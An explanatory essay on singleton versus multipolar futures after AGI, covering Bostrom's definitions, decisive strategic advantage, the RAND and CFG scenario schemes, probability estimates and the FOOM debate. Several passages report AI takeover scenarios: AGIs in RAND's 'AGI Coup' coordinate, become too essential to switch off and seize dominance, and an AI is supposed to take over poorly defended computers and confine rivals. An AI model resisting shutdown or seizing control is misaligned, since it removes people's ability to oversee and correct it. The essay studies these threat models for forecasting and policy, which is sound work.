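# One power or many after AGI: singleton and multipolar outcomes as the main division of future scenarios

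## What a singleton is, and what counts as many powers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Many descriptions of the world after AGI begin by counting the independent powers at the top. If there is only one, the world is a singleton. If two or more agencies keep enough power that none can overrule the rest, the world is multipolar, and the number of such agencies is its polarity. An agency may be a state, a company, a machine or something much vaguer, and the vaguer cases cause most of the difficulty in applying these terms.

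The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's account, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

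Both powers are abilities, so a singleton need not collect taxes as long as it could. The first power is a high bar. A government that would probably win a war against its strongest opponent does not meet it, because a threat remains. A world dictator whose generals could depose him at will does not meet it either, though the generals might if they act together. Supremacy is also relative to what is within reach. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to matter. The definition does not specify how long a singleton must last, though Bostrom says one might achieve perpetual stability with good enough surveillance and similar technologies.

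Bostrom describes the 2005 note, which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. An appendix to his *Existential Risks* (2002) already uses the word "singleton" in an argument about digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly and so evolve very fast. Minds that spent all their resources productively would outcompete minds that spent some on valuable but unproductive activities, which he calls hobbies. A society could correct for this by taxing the non-hobbyists, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it. The correction therefore works only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he called a singleton. The term originally covered any agent that would let a civilisation steer its own evolution, and did not specify a form of government.

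### Bostrom's examples

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), if no other entity could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a human mind that is transferred to a computer, becomes superintelligent through enhancement, and then comes to dominate the world.

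Bostrom also counts some cases with no ruler as singletons. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who holds them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense, and that agency would be a singleton. This is a very loose use of the word "agency". People who want the same thing can still quarrel over how to get it, and Bostrom does not say how much they can quarrel and still count as one agency.

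His last example is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, and the code spreads until everybody follows it. Bostrom adds the condition that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society. A universal rule against theft would presumably fall short, since a world without theft could still drift into an arms race.

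According to Bostrom, these cases share one property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all changed course together but each would lose by changing alone. He considered the concept useful because a species with this ability may develop very differently from one without it. He thought that even with this ability a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that Earth-originating life would more likely than not form one eventually.

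A world government in the ordinary sense, with a legislature, courts and an administration, is therefore only one kind of singleton. A world parliament whose member states kept their own nuclear forces would look like a world government but would not be a singleton, because it would fail the first of Bostrom's tests.

A singleton can also be internally diverse. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many kinds of people pursuing unrelated goals, and notes that the inhabitants or their representatives might decide what the singleton does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. It might even promote internal diversity if that helped it reach its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement,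 since only some would.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the usual account of how a singleton might form, one contender first gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A DSA describes what one contender could do to the others, while "singleton" describes the world as a whole. A DSA does not always lead to a singleton, because the contender may decline to use it. A singleton can also form by agreement or by converging values without any contender ever having had a DSA.

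Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. An AI that wiped out humanity and perished in the same attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

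The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the standard historical test, and people disagree about the result. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) put Bostrom's chapter on the subject to an online reading group. One participant, JoshuaFox, argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. On this view, losing a few more cities would not have crippled it and might have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but Lumifer's objection seems stronger, because a decisive strategic advantage requires the power to leave the survivors unable to fight on, as well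 as to inflict terrible damage.

### A few rivals, or a crowd

LessWrong's glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This is looser than the definition given at the start. A federation that every state joined voluntarily would be multipolar under LessWrong's wording, because nobody took over. It could easily still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which depends on whether anyone can overrule everyone else, however they gained that ability.

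The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the singleton case "AI monotheism" and the alternative "AI polytheism". In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he asks what a polytheistic world would look like with, say, trillions of AIs in some economic or military equilibrium, and complains that hardly anyone has worked this out. He distinguishes that world from an oligopoly, in which a few AIs of comparable strength compete.

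The two cases call for different tools. With a handful of powers, each one's best move depends on what specific other powers will do, and all of them know it. Analysts study such situations with game theory. They write down the players, their options and their payoffs, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. The outcome then depends heavily on details such as who can make a believable threat, and a single leader's decision can change it for everybody.

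In a population of trillions, one agent's decision changes almost nothing, so the useful questions are about prices, wages and rates of reproduction, and the tools for answering them come from economics and evolutionary theory. Suppose that one type of agent grows by 10 per cent per period and another, which uses some of its resources for things other than growth, by 9 per cent. If they start in equal numbers and nothing interferes, the first type outnumbers the second by about 2.5 to one after 100 periods and by more than 9,000 to one after 1,000, even if no agent intends this. There is a sliding scale between the oligopoly and the crowd, and a world could move along it as AIs copy themselves or combine.

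Polarity depends on the number of top-level powers, not the size of the population. If trillions of AIs trade under one enforcer that none of them can resist, they live in a singleton. If they trade under the laws of today's governments, and those governments can enforce their laws, then the governments are the top-level powers. The number of AIs determines the polarity only if no power stands above them.

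### Why a hegemon is not a singleton

Scholars of international relations and writers on AI use some of the same words differently. In international relations, a world is unipolar when it has one great power, bipolar when it has two and multipolar when it has more. Many scholars called the 1990s unipolar because, after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, no other state came close to the United States in wealth and military reach combined. Some writers on AI use "unipolar" as a synonym for "singleton", which could mislead readers into thinking that the United States was a singleton in the 1990s.

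The United States was not a singleton in the 1990s. Russia kept a nuclear arsenal after 1991, and Bostrom observed in 2002 that both countries still had huge stockpiles. The United States could not have disarmed Russia without risking its own destruction, so it could not prevent every threat to its existence. It also lacked the second power a singleton needs. It could not tax China or redraw India's borders at will, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American objections. By the definitions used here, the world of the 1990s was multipolar, and so was the Cold War world of two superpowers.

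A very lopsided world can therefore still be multipolar. Russia's economy in the 1990s was a small fraction of America's, but its missiles let it prevent its own subjugation. It would have lost that ability if a rival had the kind of superiority Bostrom imagines in *Superintelligence*, where one nation is so far ahead that it can disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. A nation with that button would hold a DSA, and it would create a singleton if it pressed the button and kept its rivals disarmed.

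### Three borderline cases

**A treaty with strong enforcement.** In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught cheating could not block its own punishment. The Soviet Union refused. Bostrom's 2014 book counts a strong set of global norms as a singleton if the norms include effective provisions for their own enforcement. But states under the Baruch Plan would have kept their armies, taxes and borders, so whether it would have created a singleton depends on what the agency could have done if one of them had expelled its inspectors. If the agency could have stopped that state with its own forces, there is a fairly good case for calling the agency supreme.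 If it had to ask the American air force, the treaty would have been an agreement among several powers and would have lasted only as long as they wanted it to.

**Two AIs that have merged their goals.** Suppose two AIs, each with its own data centres and weapons, start with different goals, *A* and *B*. They agree that both will pursue a weighted mixture, *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*, where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and reflects their bargaining strength. If each AI has replaced its old goal with the mixture, neither has a motive to cheat, and Bostrom's example of converging values suggests counting them as one agency. If each still has its old goal and keeps to the mixture only while the bargain benefits it, they are two powers at peace. The two cases could look identical from outside for a long time, but they differ in what each AI would do if it saw a chance to win outright.

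A **minimal enforcer** is a machine that prevents a short list of disasters and leaves everything else alone. In Grace's reading group, a participant named diegocaleiro argued that a singleton could be a specialist like this, able only to block certain destructive evolutionary changes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a singleton with so limited a capacity would matter much, and was not sure what it would even mean. His doubt about its importance rests partly on his view of evolution, which differs from Bostrom's, but his doubt about its meaning is harder to dismiss. An enforcer that could do far more but holds back easily passes both of Bostrom's tests, since they concern ability. A true specialist may fail them. If it can stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon but cannot stop two states from fighting an ordinary war over a province, then nobody at the highest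 level controls who holds the territory.

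## Scenario schemes that sort futures by the number of powers

Several writers organise their scenarios by how many powers each one contains. A scheme's master axis is the division it makes first and on which its other distinctions depend. Millidge's January 2026 split between AI monotheism and AI polytheism is the clearest example, because the later questions differ on each side. If one AI controls everything, what matters is what goals that AI has and whether its makers managed to choose them. If many AIs of roughly equal strength coexist, it matters whether there are few or very many, how easily one can attack another, and how competition affects their values over time.

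*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, applies the same division to forecasts in which AGI arrives within two to five years. It describes most of the plausible ones as leaning unipolar. These include hopeful futures, in which a government nationalises the AI companies or works closely with them, and grim ones, in which an AGI escapes control and takes over. Sorting by polarity therefore puts some very good and some very bad futures in the same category, and they have to be separated later.

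### Counting the developers

Larger schemes usually pair polarity, or something close to it, with a second axis. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their first axis is how centralised AGI development is, ranging from a single actor or small coalition building AGI to many actors being able to build it. Their second axis is the geopolitical result. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or something may halt its development. They chose futures with very large effects over the most probable ones, and do not claim that the eight cover every possibility.

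| | Strengthens the US | Strengthens US adversaries | Weakens both | AGI halted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI favours attackers because it is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and does not let the technology spread. Foreign projects reach AGI more than a year later and are years behind in putting it to use. The delay might be due to American export controls on chips or to security good enough to stop theft. American AGI speeds up research in fields such as materials science and biology,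 and benefits the economy and the armed forces. The US government decides who else gets access.

The Wild Frontier assumes instead that AGI is cheap and easy to build. Advanced chips are widely available, and models spread because developers publish them or thieves steal them. Companies, criminals and political radicals all use AGI. Less careful builders deploy dangerous systems, and governments strain their resources trying to deal with everything at once. In this scenario, the United States and its rivals all become weaker because states lose power to a wider set of actors.

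Cold War 2 is in the same row of the table, but in this scenario AGI stays so expensive that only states and large firms can build it, and the United States and China end up roughly level. The row for several actors therefore includes a standoff between two powers as well as an unrestrained contest among many.

RAND's team chose centralisation as an axis because of its interviews with 26 people, among them AI researchers and former policymakers. The team first showed them scenarios grouped by whether humanity manages to govern AGI, and the interviewees regularly brought up centralisation as a critical influence on the outcome, though not the only one. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, while a world with many would put AGI in untrustworthy hands. Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor". The interviews are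 only mild evidence for the axis, because the team had already shown people the contrast before asking what mattered. The early scenarios included one country seizing control of AGI and an anarchy of non-state actors.

Pavel and colleagues also admit that their two axes are not fully independent. If training becomes cheaper, more actors can build AGI, and it becomes harder for the United States to dominate. This fits the idea of a master axis, on which the other distinctions are supposed to depend. But political decisions, such as those about chip exports, also change how many actors can build AGI, so the influence runs in both directions.

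*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers a second scheme. It places five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In Plateau, progress stalls and small, cheap models spread widely. In Big AI, a few American firms dominate the market with capable AI agents. In Diplomacy, a frightening accident leads governments to cooperate on safety. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete through state-backed projects. In Takeoff, AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. Each scenario has two endings.

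*The future of AI*, a summary page from the Centre for Future Generations, presents speed and concentration as the two key variables behind the scenarios, but the Centre says its team started with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI. The team kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised those after hearing from outside experts.

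Several of the nine questions concern concentration. One is whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, another is whether America's lead over China is under a year, and a third is whether anyone has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a very powerful system. Concentration therefore matters a good deal in this scheme, but the team did not begin by dividing futures into those with one power and those with many. The two axes are mostly a guide for readers, and Özcan and her co-authors say the axes are not precisely defined and each scenario's position is approximate.

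### Who builds AGI and who ends up with power

RAND and the Centre for Future Generations both count the actors who build AGI. The number of powers in the world that follows can be different, and some of their scenarios show how.

Big AI is a good example because its two endings begin from the same market, in which three American companies hold roughly 85 per cent of world sales of advanced AI by mid-2027. In the ending called The Agent Economy, the companies become very rich and unpopular, but they do not dictate policy. In Silicon Blackmail, they discover that they are indispensable. They warn the European Union that stronger data protection rules might force them to withdraw their services, and the EU weakens the rules. They make similar threats to American states that propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending. By 2029 elections still take place, but legislators write their laws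 to avoid provoking the companies. Development is about equally concentrated in both endings, but governments have much less practical power in Silicon Blackmail. Neither ending is a singleton, since there are three companies and the governments presumably still have their armies.

In RAND's "AGI Coup" scenario, a few companies race to build AGI and deploy it hastily, and the AGIs turn out to be able to coordinate with one another. They pursue their own aims, become too essential to switch off, and form a coalition that becomes the dominant geopolitical actor, leaving none of the developers in charge. If the coalition holds together and can put down any challenge, the outcome is a single power, even though several developers built AGI.

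Several powers can also remain when AGI development is concentrated. The New '90s, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, has one clear leader in AGI but does not describe the United States disarming anyone, and they compare the result to the period after the Cold War. If Russia or China kept a working nuclear deterrent, the world would still be multipolar, as it was in the 1990s.

We therefore cannot tell from a one-year lead in building AI who will finally hold power. The Centre for Future Generations considered including decisive strategic advantage, which it described as AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence, among its core questions. The team left it out as a downstream effect because they thought superintelligence would probably bring it about. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of questions, but it leaves their concentration axis without a measure of whether the leader can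 turn its lead into supremacy, which is the main thing a reader interested in singletons would want to know.

### Putting probabilities on the outcomes

A LessWrong post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, sorts futures by final power instead. Its author expects advanced AI to shift military power between nations so fast that the situation cannot last, and sees three kinds of stable outcome:

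- In a unipolar outcome, one nation gets a DSA and uses it to control the course of the future.
- In a multipolar outcome, no nation has a DSA, and this remains so until at least the end of the century.
- In an existential catastrophe, humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future.

The author thinks these outcomes are stable because a nation that held a decisive strategic advantage would very probably use it to entrench itself. It is hard to imagine several nations gaining such an advantage in turn and each letting it lapse. The author estimates about a 50 per cent chance of reaching one of these three outcomes by the end of 2031.

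The author illustrates each outcome with stories. In one unipolar story, rivals discover a nation's superintelligence project, and the nation stalls them with token concessions while it secretly finishes the project. The author thinks a few months might be enough, and points out that two years passed between a defector's disclosure of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons work and the first foreign inspections. In one multipolar story, the leading nations stay close in strength and deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that races for dominance, until they sign a treaty that AIs enforce. In another, the nuclear states put all frontier AI development in a single datacentre complex under inspection, and together build one superintelligence that tries to please all their governments. The author classes this last story as multipolar, even though it has only one developer,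 because no nation can overrule the others.

To get the probabilities, the author estimates how likely the leading project is to attempt each outcome, then multiplies that by the attempt's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The last column below gives the rest of each attempt's probability.

| The leading project attempts | Chance of this attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted and no catastrophe | Attempted and catastrophe |
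| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 (about 17%) | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 (50%) |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 (25%) | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 (about 8%) |

The two columns of results add up to 5/12 for good outcomes and 7/12 for catastrophe, so the author puts the probability of catastrophe at about 58 per cent. Attempts at a unipolar outcome account for six-sevenths of that. The author considers them twice as likely as attempts at a multipolar outcome, but so much more dangerous that a good multipolar outcome is more likely than a good unipolar one. The author considers them dangerous because a race leaves little room for safety work and the winner might misuse the power.

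These inputs are one person's judgement, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, the unipolar and multipolar outcomes would be equally likely.

The calculation also assumes that a project which avoids catastrophe gets the outcome it was trying for. But in one of the post's own stories, a nation secretly pursues a DSA, the other nuclear states catch it, and it joins a multinational project under heavy threats, so an attempt at a unipolar outcome produces a multipolar one. If half of the non-catastrophic attempts at dominance ended this way, the probability of a unipolar outcome would fall to 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and that of a multipolar outcome would rise to 1/3, while catastrophe would stay at 58 per cent. The 17 and 25 per cent are therefore better read as the probabilities that the leader attempts each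 outcome and avoids catastrophe than as the probabilities that each outcome occurs.

A commenter objected that the post seemed to assume AGI would give some nation a decisive strategic advantage before it threatened everyone's existence. The author replied that an AI takeover during the struggle between nations was the most likely result. The scheme sorts futures by the number of powers only if people are still in charge, and it counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe whether one AI rules or many do.

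### Why polarity might come first

The argument for sorting futures first by the number of powers, which critics dispute, is that this number changes which other questions are worth asking. Bostrom points out that a singleton can solve global coordination problems. Suppose everybody would be safer if nobody built a certain weapon. A single power would only need to want a ban. With five powers, each needs to know that the other four are complying, so the ban depends on inspections, threats, and what each thinks it could gain by cheating. A forecaster who expects a singleton should study how it will form its goals and whether anyone can influence them. A forecaster who expects five powers also needs to study how they bargain, because even exact knowledge of their goals might not be enough to predict the outcome.

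The number of powers also matters for economics. Discussions of wages, capital and investment after AGI usually assume that many independent agents will trade under laws similar to today's. Millidge argues that wealth and ownership mean nothing under a singleton, because people own things only at its whim. "Nothing" is too strong, since a singleton might choose to uphold property, and a democratic world republic very probably would. But competition between states gives owners some protection today, because investors can take their money to another country if one government confiscates factories. Under a singleton they would have no other government to turn to, so property would be only as safe as the singleton chose to make it. Someone who buys shares in an AI company to provide for life after AGI is therefore relying on either a multipolar world or a very law-abiding singleton.

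Polarity also affects how many chances people get at alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If the first AGI quickly becomes a singleton, its makers have to get its goals right the first time, because nobody can correct it afterwards. This worries Millidge because hardly any difficult problem has been solved without trial and error. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. A few years of practice on earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. In a world of many AIs, people can keep learning this way, since a flawed AGI would soon face better successors and well-behaved AIs might contain it in the meantime.

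That advantage is weaker if attack is much easier than defence, because one rogue AI could do immense damage before the others stopped it. Alignment would also have to survive long competition with AIs that devote no resources to human welfare, so aligning AIs at the start would not be enough. A singleton could also be a human world government, which could presumably retrain its AIs when they went wrong. Even so, someone working on alignment would set different priorities depending on which world they expected. For a machine singleton, almost everything depends on the design of one system before it takes power. For a multipolar world, it makes sense to put much more effort into detecting and containing bad systems and keeping good ones competitive.

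The practical argument for this division is that governments would need opposite policies depending on whether they expect one power or many. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nation that wants a unipolar outcome needs secrecy, speed, heavy military research and an extremely hawkish attitude. Nations that want a multipolar outcome mostly need transparency, ways to verify what others are doing, and trust between the nuclear powers. A government cannot fully pursue both, because if its secret project were discovered, other nations would no longer trust it as a partner in inspections.

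Some evidence suggests that officials and experts would act on such expectations. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual processes. A first-mover advantage can be much smaller than a DSA, so these participants may not have expected a singleton. But if people favour haste when they expect a moderate advantage, they would presumably favour it more if they expected the winner to take everything.

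Governments can also partly influence polarity, which makes it a useful axis for a scheme written to advise them. Pavel and colleagues list export controls, research funding and international governance as possible ways to make AGI development more or less centralised. These measures affect the number of developers, so they would change the number of final powers only indirectly.

Governments can also prepare without knowing which future will arrive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They present this as an alternative to both winning the AGI race and slowing it down.

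## The case for expecting a singleton

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls its truth an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. The hypothesis sets no date, so it could be true even if dozens of governments and companies ran their own AGIs for centuries first. A forecaster could accept it and still think a multipolar world in 2040 is very likely.

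### Bostrom's long-run premises

The first premise is a historical trend towards political organisation on a larger scale. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently they have added multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governance. Bostrom, who cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for this trend, says that extrapolating it leads to a singleton. The recent steps are weaker evidence than the early ones, because the United Nations cannot overrule the United States the way a nation state can overrule its cities. The trend also gives very little indication of when a singleton would form.

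Technology might make the last step easier. Bostrom lists better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communications and AI. A world government could use lie detection to find disloyal generals, and treaty inspectors could use it to question a foreign minister about hidden weapons. But as more of life and the economy moves online, encryption may make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. A singleton based on shared values would presumably have much less need to read people's messages. Bostrom does not say which of these opposing effects he expects to be larger.

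Support for a singleton might also grow gradually if the world has problems that only a singleton can solve and people become more aware of them. Arms races are one such problem, since they are expensive even when nobody fights. A catastrophe, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, could speed this up. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. But neither came close to being a singleton, so even disasters on that scale have not yet persuaded the great powers to give up their armies. Bostrom also allows that if the disadvantages of creating a singleton outweighed the benefits, people who recognized this might resist and make one less likely.

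### Conquest by a leader

Bostrom's remaining premise is that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things from individual molecules. The agency could then use its lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the current form of this argument the dominance doctrine. In this argument, AI systems first take over most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Better AI then produces better AI, and any gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing. The leader also uses its AI to develop weapons, such as missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and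 enormous swarms of drones. Eventually the leader can neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself, and it uses threats or force to shut down their AI programmes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Some supporters of the doctrine hope to avoid a fight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, proposes that the United States offer China and others a deal once it is clear that America will win (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). Those countries would accept limits on the spread of AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Although this would be an agreement, its terms would depend on what the United States could do to any country that refused.

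Three things have to go right for the leader to form a singleton. Its lead must grow faster than rivals can close it by copying or theft. Its military advantage must amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. Rivals must also fail to act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rivals who fear such dominance may take preventive action, so the prospect of a singleton could provoke an attack that prevents one.

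The dominance doctrine also assumes that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control. If they cannot, the winning state will not rule, but the superintelligence could still do so as a singleton. Even if the operators keep control, Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether the winning state would remain internally stable.

The leader must also want to use its advantage. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that considerations that might hold back a human organisation would restrain an AI less effectively. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) replies that a superintelligent power may never gain a large enough advantage, and that even a large enough advantage does not always lead to a singleton. This shows that domination by a single AI is not certain, but it is a much weaker objection to Bostrom's claim, which is only that a singleton is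 more likely than not.

### Growth that leaves rivals no time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for expecting a singleton does not require one project to start far ahead of its rivals. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is a nickname for such a burst of improvement. Yudkowsky expected the burst to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

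Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help them build better ones. In 1968 they showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to that kind of dominance.

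Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's project had too little "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking improves the system that makes further improvements. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that one AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

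He gave a mathematical version in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Someone who keeps a fixed sum in a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total interest received after time *t* is *y* = *mt*. If they reinvest the interest instead, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially, as eᵐᵗ. Yudkowsky argued that people with more or less constant brains had already produced roughly exponential technological progress, so it would be odd if the curve kept the same shape once the researchers themselves were improving. He thought growth would either peter out or explode, because a moderate takeoff would require diminishing returns to follow exactly the right law, which he considered unlikely.

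The equations do not support such a sharp choice. One reader objected that *m* can take any value and that no value separates slow growth from fast. Diminishing returns need not stop growth. If ability improves at a rate equal to its square root, it eventually grows roughly as *t*²/4, without stalling or exploding.

In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky made a more modest claim, that an AI was unlikely to happen to develop on a human timescale. He compared that timescale to the narrow range of temperatures people can live in, which is rare in the universe. A reader called Phil replied that AI would start out on the human timescale, because people would do the early work and the AI would then depend on the human economy for parts. This is a good reply about the early years, but it doesn't address what would happen once AIs could do that work themselves.

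Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the matter as a question about returns. If an AI spends some of its ability on improving itself, how much further improvement does that make possible? He illustrated this with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He then described three cases for AI:

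- If *k* is below 1, each improvement makes the next one so much harder that self-improvement fizzles out.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- If *k* is far above 1, the first AI to sustain the process vastly improves itself before it even needs new chip factories.

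Even the third case could leave many powers if knowledge spread quickly enough. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead today because discoveries cross borders, so a country such as China can grow fast by easily importing them. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Self-improvement would therefore produce a singleton only if few of the leading AI project's improvements reached its rivals.

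In Yudkowsky's extreme version of such a world, only a few projects lead, and they keep most of their research secret. Their designs differ too much for them to share improvements easily. One AI finds an important algorithm and can run on more and more hardware without splitting into parts with different goals. Its abilities jump towards the end of this process, turning a seven-day lead into an advantage large enough to shut down or confine any competitor.

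The value of a seven-day lead depends on how fast the projects are improving. If ability doubles every four months, a project that is a week ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 4 per cent more capable. If ability doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. Yudkowsky favoured the single-winner outcome mostly because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about everything else. In his most extreme example, which he did not think plausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology in five seconds, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in that time.

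So the argument works if the returns are high enough, but Yudkowsky described their size as an open problem. He also conceded to Hanson that a world of many competing AIs was not completely unthinkable, partly because open-source chess programs had progressed faster when their makers shared algorithms. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions had been better, says that computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky realised. This weakens the case for a small project winning through one brilliant insight more than it weakens the case for a singleton, since a project might also pull ahead by having far more chips, which are harder to copy than ideas.

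A leader could in principle outgrow everyone without attacking anyone, as UberTool planned to do. But being much richer would not be enough to make it a singleton, because a poorer rival could still deter it with nuclear weapons, as Russia deterred richer countries in the 1990s. The leader would have to develop a way to stop the rival's missiles, and the rival would have to let it do so.

### Agreement and shared values

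States might also create a singleton without any one of them gaining power over the rest. *Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post, starts from the fact that military competition is costly, so all states could gain by spending the money on something else. The security dilemma keeps them from disarming, because a country that disarms alone is vulnerable to its neighbours. They can promise not to exploit this, but nothing stops them from breaking the promise. If a single trusted agency held all the serious weapons, no country would have to rely on its neighbours' promises.

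David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that AIs would have to enforce such a deal, with enough military power that no member could pull out by disabling the surveillance on its own territory. The major powers would therefore have to trust these AIs with more force than they kept for themselves. If a nuclear state refused to join, Matolcsi would offer it a guarantee of sovereignty, and perhaps a larger share of resources, in return for dismantling its arsenal. If it still refused, the coalition would have to defend against its weapons or disable them, and a deal that most states had agreed to would then be imposed on the rest by conquest.

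A weaker treaty might only delay a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* describes a multipolar world in which international treaties halt AI development before anyone gains a decisive advantage. A singleton could still appear later if the balance of power changed.

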